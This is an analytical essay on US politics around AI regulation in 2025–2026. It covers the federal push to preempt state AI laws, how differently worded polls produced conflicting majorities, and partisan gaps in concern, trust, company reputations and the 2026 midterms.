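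On December 11, Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025) describes it as aimed at preempting state regulation. Trump said companies "can't go to California, New York and various other places" for approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold grants. The White House said it would not target laws against fraud or laws protecting consumers and children.

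*Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reported in June 2026 that states had introduced more AI bills than the year before, despite the order. Illinois lawmakers had almost unanimously passed one that required independent audits of AI developers. The White House had then given no sign that it would sue a state or withhold money under the order. But Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026) reports that by August the Justice Department had filed in support of a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of people. The filing is hard to reconcile with the promise to leave consumer protection alone.

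In Congress, the main proposals of 2026 combined preemption with federal rules. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After members of both parties attacked it, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* noted the bill's independent checks and mandatory safety frameworks but criticized its preemption of state safeguards and its lack of a channel for whistleblowers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in a House committee. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September that would go further, imposing a duty of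 care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models, while still overriding state laws.

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed neither a moratorium nor a national standard. Democrats won control of both chambers in November and take over in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard is possible. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any such law would have to overcome a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

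### Five polls on preemption

Four organizations, all with an interest in the results, sponsored the five polls compared here. Axios appears to have reported only the last one, from Tech Oversight Project, in January 2026.

The advocacy group Common Sense Media had already organized a coalition against the moratorium when it commissioned a poll from Echelon Insights. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% opposed including the ten-year ban in the budget bill, and Mahoning Matters adds that 25% supported it. The Institute for Family Studies, whose scholars had criticized the moratorium as a danger to children and families, worked with YouGov on both of its polls, reported in *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) and *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1*. Morning Consult conducted the last two polls,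 for TechNet and Tech Oversight Project.

| Sponsor | Interviews, 2025 | Respondents | Choice or proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | May 20–22 | 1,022 voters | A budget bill provision barring state regulation of AI for ten years | 59% oppose, 25% support |
| Institute for Family Studies | June 18 | 763 people who voted in 2024 | "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years" | 55% oppose, 18% support, 27% not sure |
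| Institute for Family Studies | November | Voters, number not given | Adding to "a military spending bill" a provision to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence" | 57% oppose, 19% support, 24% not sure |
| TechNet | November 22–24 | 1,978 registered voters | "A single national development policy" or "50 individual states mandating their own development policies" | 75% national, 25% states |
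| Tech Oversight Project | December 17–19 | 1,800 registered voters | States "should have the ability to pass laws regarding AI" or "should be prohibited" from doing so | 57% able, 24% prohibited, 18% not sure |

The first three polls measured opinion about a moratorium, since none of the questions mentioned federal rules that would replace state laws. Their results are similar, with opposition between 55% and 59% and support between 18% and 25%. None of the three measured opinion about a funding condition, although the Senate bill already contained one when YouGov did its June interviews. In November, some people may also have objected to putting AI policy in a military bill, whatever they thought of the policy.

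Common Sense Media's other results show how much opposition can rise when a question includes an argument. Echelon put three questions to the same 1,022 people. When asked about the provision, 59% opposed it. When the question added that stopping states from regulating AI could weaken protections for children, 70% said Congress should not do so. And 81% agreed with a statement that AI was exciting but risky and "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The 59% is the best of these figures because that question was the least leading.

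### One firm, two majorities

The two Morning Consult polls seem to contradict each other. In November, 75% of registered voters wanted a single national policy, and less than a month later 57% wanted states to be able to pass their own laws. The samples were very similar, and 44% of each had voted for Trump in 2024. Voters also probably didn't change their minds between the polls, because YouGov had already found 57% against blocking the states in November.

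The poll results differed mainly because the questions offered different alternatives. TechNet asked people to choose between one national policy and 50 separate state policies. It did not ask whether a national policy should prevent states from adding their own rules. Tech Oversight Project asked whether states should be allowed to legislate, but not whether there should also be a national policy. A voter who wants federal rules that apply everywhere, with states free to go further, would choose "national" in the first poll and side with the states in the second.

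Many voters must hold some such combination of views. If both polls describe the same electorate, the smallest possible overlap between the two majorities is

75% + 57% − 100% = 32%

At least about a third of registered voters would therefore have given both answers. Other results suggest the true share is larger. In the Echelon poll, 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. Among TechNet's own respondents, 70% agreed that national standards would be crucial and "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents".

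TechNet also left out a "not sure" answer, but that can't explain the reversal. If every unsure voter in the December poll had chosen to prohibit state laws, support for prohibiting them would still have been only about 43%. Even if 18% of TechNet's respondents had answered "not sure", and all of them had come from the national side, that side would still have had 57%.

The reasons attached to the answers probably mattered more. The Tech Oversight poll presented state laws as a way to "address local needs and concerns", which would help residents, and a prohibition as a way to spare companies a patchwork of regulations. The question also began with the statement that Trump had signed an order restricting states from enacting AI laws. This overstated what the order did, and it may have made Trump's critics more likely to favor state laws.

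The questions in TechNet's poll leaned the other way, toward a national standard. Before first choosing between national and state policies, respondents answered questions about the AI race with China and whether a national standard would keep the country competitive. 71% then chose a national policy. They next answered 12 more questions. Most of these presented state laws as a burden or a national standard as a benefit, and only one also gave the case for the states. When Morning Consult asked respondents to choose again "after learning more", the share rose to 75%, the figure TechNet published. The extra questions therefore added at most a few points to an already large majority. The poll can't show how much the earlier questions about China contributed.

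Axios and TechNet each overstated a poll result. Axios wrote that most Americans "oppose preemption from the federal government", but the December question was about prohibiting state AI laws altogether. Someone could oppose that and still want federal law to prevail where it conflicts with state law. TechNet claimed that Americans "overwhelmingly" wanted Congress to take the lead on AI, rather than the states or anyone else. Only 49% chose Congress, and respondents could not pick the states by name because the other options were the president and "someone else". TechNet also reported that 68% thought state and local authorities should not set security standards for AI, but the question was about "national security standards", which few people would expect local governments to set.

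Fox News did include state governments as an option when it asked registered voters in December who should oversee AI. No option won a majority. The technology industry itself got 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24% and the president 11%. These results are hard to reconcile with an overwhelming preference for either level of government. They also mean that Congress can't use either Morning Consult poll to predict how voters would judge the bills of 2026. To find that out, a pollster would have to describe both the federal protections people would gain and the state laws they would lose.

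### Did the polls affect the votes?

Common Sense Media released its poll a month before the Senate vote and used it to argue for removing the moratorium. The group reported that 52% of voters were less likely to support the budget bill because of the provision. Neither Axios nor Covington's lawyers credit a poll with changing a senator's vote in their accounts of the July 1 vote. Senators also heard from 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors who opposed the provision, and the senators' states stood to lose broadband money.

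In November, the Institute for Family Studies wondered why Congress and the White House kept pushing preemption when they already knew how unpopular it was. The institute did not claim that its June poll had changed minds in Washington.

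## How far Republicans and Democrats differed on AI

Three accounts of AI and party politics from November 2025 seemed to contradict one another. Anderson and Bishop (2025) reported in the Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that concern no longer differed by party. On November 20, Axios warned that AI would add to Republicans' political trouble. The next day, the Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) called opposition to preemption bipartisan.

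All three could be right, because people use "partisan division" for several different things:

- a gap in concern, when one party's supporters worry more about AI
- a gap in support for rules, when one party's supporters want more regulation
- a gap in trust, when one party's supporters have more faith in the government to make good rules
- a gap in views of AI companies
- a split inside one party, when its supporters disagree with each other or with their leaders

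The partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Republicans and Democrats who give the same answer to a question. In 2025 its size depended heavily on which AI issue pollsters asked about.

### Equal concern, unequal trust

Pew surveyed 5,023 adults on June 9–15, 2025, and found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, but their figure fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025. The Democratic figure rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025.

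Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned about AI in Pew's June 2025 poll, but this may have been temporary, because one party's concern was rising while the other's was falling. A later poll by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, is consistent with this. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 46% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were more anxious than hopeful about AI in October 2026. Navigator's question differs from Pew's, so the two results don't form a single trend.

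In 2025, the parties already differed on whom they trusted to regulate AI. A separate Pew survey of 3,605 adults on March 24–30 found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate it effectively. A third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Most people in both parties distrusted China.

The reversal suggests that Democrats' suspicion of regulators may have depended on who was in charge, since Trump had taken office two months earlier. To confirm that, Pew would need answers to the same question from when a Democrat was president. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found a similar combination when it surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. It described AI as "not a polarized issue", but Republicans and Democrats differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

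Republicans and Democrats were closer on rules than on trust. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a 2025 survey that Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an organization concerned with American competitiveness in technology. Eighty-eight percent of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% of all adults preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. The question was about maintaining rules, so someone could agree and still oppose every new one. Gallup also did not ask which rules people had in mind.

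In these 2025 surveys, Republicans and Democrats differed by one percentage point on concern about AI, nine on safety rules and 18 on trust in the United States. Gallup found a wider gap on foreign policy, where 58% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans wanted the country to develop AI with a broad group of allies.

### Same direction, different strength

Supporters of both parties opposed the moratorium, though Republicans did so by smaller margins. In the Echelon poll for Common Sense Media, Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. In the June poll by YouGov and the Institute for Family Studies, Trump voters opposed it by 44% to 23% and Harris voters by 65% to 14%.

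Subtracting support from opposition separates direction from strength:

Trump voters: 44 − 23 = 21

Harris voters: 65 − 14 = 51

Both groups leaned against the moratorium, but Harris voters did so by a margin 30 points larger. Part of that difference reflects uncertainty, since about 33% of Trump voters and 21% of Harris voters gave neither answer. Among those who took a side, 66% of Trump voters and 82% of Harris voters opposed the moratorium, a gap about a fifth smaller than the one among all respondents.

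"Bipartisan" fairly describes the direction of opinion, but the word can obscure that less than half of Trump voters opposed the moratorium. These figures also don't show how strongly individuals felt. Among all voters in the June poll, 36% strongly opposed it and 19% somewhat opposed it, but a group could reach the same total with a much larger share of mild opposition.

Republicans' answers were also closer to those of all voters when the question included an argument. On Echelon's plainest question, Republican opposition to the ban was nine points lower than opposition among all voters. On the two questions that argued against the ban, 68% and 78% of Republicans sided with the states, two and three points below all voters. A sponsor that wants to show more agreement between the parties can choose an argument that appeals to both.

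Echelon's 50% to 31% result also shows that Republicans were divided, as were their leaders in Congress, who fought over preemption in the budget and defense bills. Another split appeared in May 2026. *Poll* (2026), a news story about a survey of Trump and Harris voters, reports that 51% of Trump voters who did not identify with his MAGA movement expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, compared with 42% of those who did.

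The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* goes further and calls support for rapid AI development "a political loser for Republicans". Its survey found that Trump voters in Republican states preferred candidates who would regulate AI companies. But the institute campaigns against preemption, and asking people to judge candidates on AI can't show whether they would consider AI when voting.

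### What "Red alert" could show

The "Red alert" edition of "Behind the Curtain" made a similar leap from opinions to votes. It said Republicans expected their situation to get "much bleaker before better as AI spreads through 2026", and it presented five new polls as signs that their problems might be deeper than many feared:

- Fox News found that 46% of voters thought the administration's economic policies had hurt them and 15% thought they had helped.
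- Edelman found widespread distrust of AI.
- Marquette Law School found that 36% of voters in Wisconsin approved of Trump's handling of the economy and 28% of his handling of inflation.
- Marist gave Democrats a 14-point lead in voting intentions for Congress.
- Reuters and Ipsos put Trump's approval at 38%.

These polls are good evidence that Republicans were in trouble, mostly over prices. But only Edelman's was about AI, and Axios didn't break down its results by party or voting intention. None of the findings in the column showed that people who distrust AI blamed Trump, though it called AI the administration's "top domestic fixation", which could give them a reason to.

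AI would lose Republicans votes only if people disliked how it was developing, held Republicans responsible and cared enough to vote differently. Edelman's figures support the first condition. The column argued for the other two without polling evidence. It also said AI might "gut new white-collar jobs", a forecast no poll could have tested in November 2025.

A measure of salience, meaning how much an issue weighs with voters against other issues, would have helped with the last condition. Suppose that AI matters enough to a share *s* of voters that it could change their vote, and that a net share *m* of them switch from a Republican to a Democrat. Each switch takes one vote from one side and gives one to the other, so the margin between the parties changes by

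2 × *s* × *m*

In December 2025, Navigator Research found that only 7% of Americans put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. If one in ten of that 7% had switched parties, the margin would have moved by 1.4 points. This is probably an overestimate, because an issue can be among someone's top five without affecting their vote. Democrats already led by 14 points in the Marist poll, so AI added at most a little to the trouble the column described.

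### AI in the 2026 midterms

AI became a more prominent issue during 2026, but from a very low level. In April, 6% of senior congressional staff listed AI and data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93% listed inflation and the cost of living, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). The share listing AI was almost the same in both parties. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts for the most important issue facing Congress, and 1% named AI.

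The surveys do not support Axios's description of AI, that same month, as "up there with jobs, the economy, immigration and climate change". In July, Pew asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. In *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) report that 29% named the economy and 7% immigration. AI is not on their list of answers, which means fewer than 4% mentioned it.

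Navigator Research found that by October, 21% of Americans put AI among their top five priorities, about as many as chose crime or taxes. The share had tripled since December, and no other issue had grown as much. Inflation was still far ahead at 61%. If one in ten of the 21% had switched their vote from a Republican to a Democrat, the margin would have moved by about four points, enough to decide a close race.

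However, it was not clear which party would have gained. Pew found in July that 22% of adults agreed with Democrats on AI policy, 23% agreed with Republicans and 51% agreed with neither. No more than 33% chose neither party on any of the other 11 issues. In September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small lead in trust to handle AI, and called this the poll's only bright spot for the party. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic advantage. One would expect results this unstable when half the public has no party preference on an issue.

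Republicans lost the midterms, as the column had warned they might. But PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), based on a survey of voters in all 50 states, emphasizes exhaustion with Trump. According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

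AI may have mattered more in local contests over data centers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed building data centers in their own communities. But that opposition didn't necessarily determine which candidates they chose.

### OpenAI's 12-point gap

Partisan division grew most clearly in views of companies. In the 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, according to Axios. The difference was one point in 2024. Gaps also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok.

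Twelve points is a lot in these rankings. The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) gives an average gap of 2.3 points for the ten highest-rated companies. It is also probably too large to be chance, although the samples were small. About 325 people rated each company between February 13 and March 3, according to Axios (2026). If 130 of them belonged to each party, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the difference would be

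1.96 × 20 × √(2/130) ≈ 4.9

Harris also changed its scoring in 2026, dropping growth, innovation, values and good causes and adding relevance. Overall scores moved by only 0.1 points on average, but that average doesn't show how the change affected the partisan gap for any one company.

OpenAI ranked 68th overall in 2026, the same as in Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024). A company's rank also depends on how other companies do, but a steady rank and a growing partisan gap are more consistent with Republicans and Democrats moving in opposite directions on OpenAI than with both parties changing their minds in the same way.

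Axios suggested that Trump's embrace of AI may have reassured Republicans. Ratings of Anthropic offer a way to test this, because the company angered his administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. If people judged AI companies mainly by their relations with Trump, Democrats should have rated Anthropic much higher than Republicans did. Their ratings differed by one point, and the company ranked 15th. But some people may have rated Anthropic before they heard about the dispute, so the small gap is only weak evidence against Axios's explanation.

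The headline, "GOP embraces AI over Dems", also overstated the poll's findings about AI itself. Less than half of Republicans (44%) said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. Forty percent of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages, a much smaller gap than the one over OpenAI.

### Did support for regulation split too?

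In four polls from 2026, majorities of both parties favored regulation. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* covers a survey of 1,032 adults, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* covers a survey of 1,330 adult citizens. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people. The table compares them with Navigator's October poll and Gallup's from the year before.

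| Poll | Interviews | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | 2025 | Maintain safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | 9 points |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb 17–Mar 20, 2026 | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| Axios, on the Vanderbilt poll | Feb 20–23, 2026 | Favor regulating AI | 56% | 61% | −5 points |
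| Navigator Research | October 2026 | Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin | October 2026 | Government is doing "too little" to regulate AI | 86% | 68% | 18 points |

The differences range from 24 points to −5, so the wording probably matters a good deal. The two "too little" questions, which invited people to judge the government's record while Trump was president, produced the widest gaps. Vanderbilt's simpler result put Republicans slightly ahead, but with about 400 people from each party, the margin of error on that difference would be roughly seven points.

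The nine-point gap between the parties in 2025 is not directly comparable with the gaps of 18 and 24 points in 2026, because Gallup asked a different question. In October 2026, Republican agreement that the government was doing too little was 15 points higher than in the Annenberg survey in late winter that year, and Democratic agreement was nine points higher. Different organizations did the two surveys, but neither result suggests that Republicans were turning against regulation.

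Naming politicians widened the gap between the parties much more. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would, while 22% of each party thought the two would have done about the same. This 65-point gap was still the smallest among the issues tested.

Competition with China also divides voters, though perhaps less sharply. In December 2025, Fox News found that Republicans were more willing than Democrats to push ahead with AI, although majorities of both preferred caution. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, September 2026) described a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents were split over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize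 keeping the lead.
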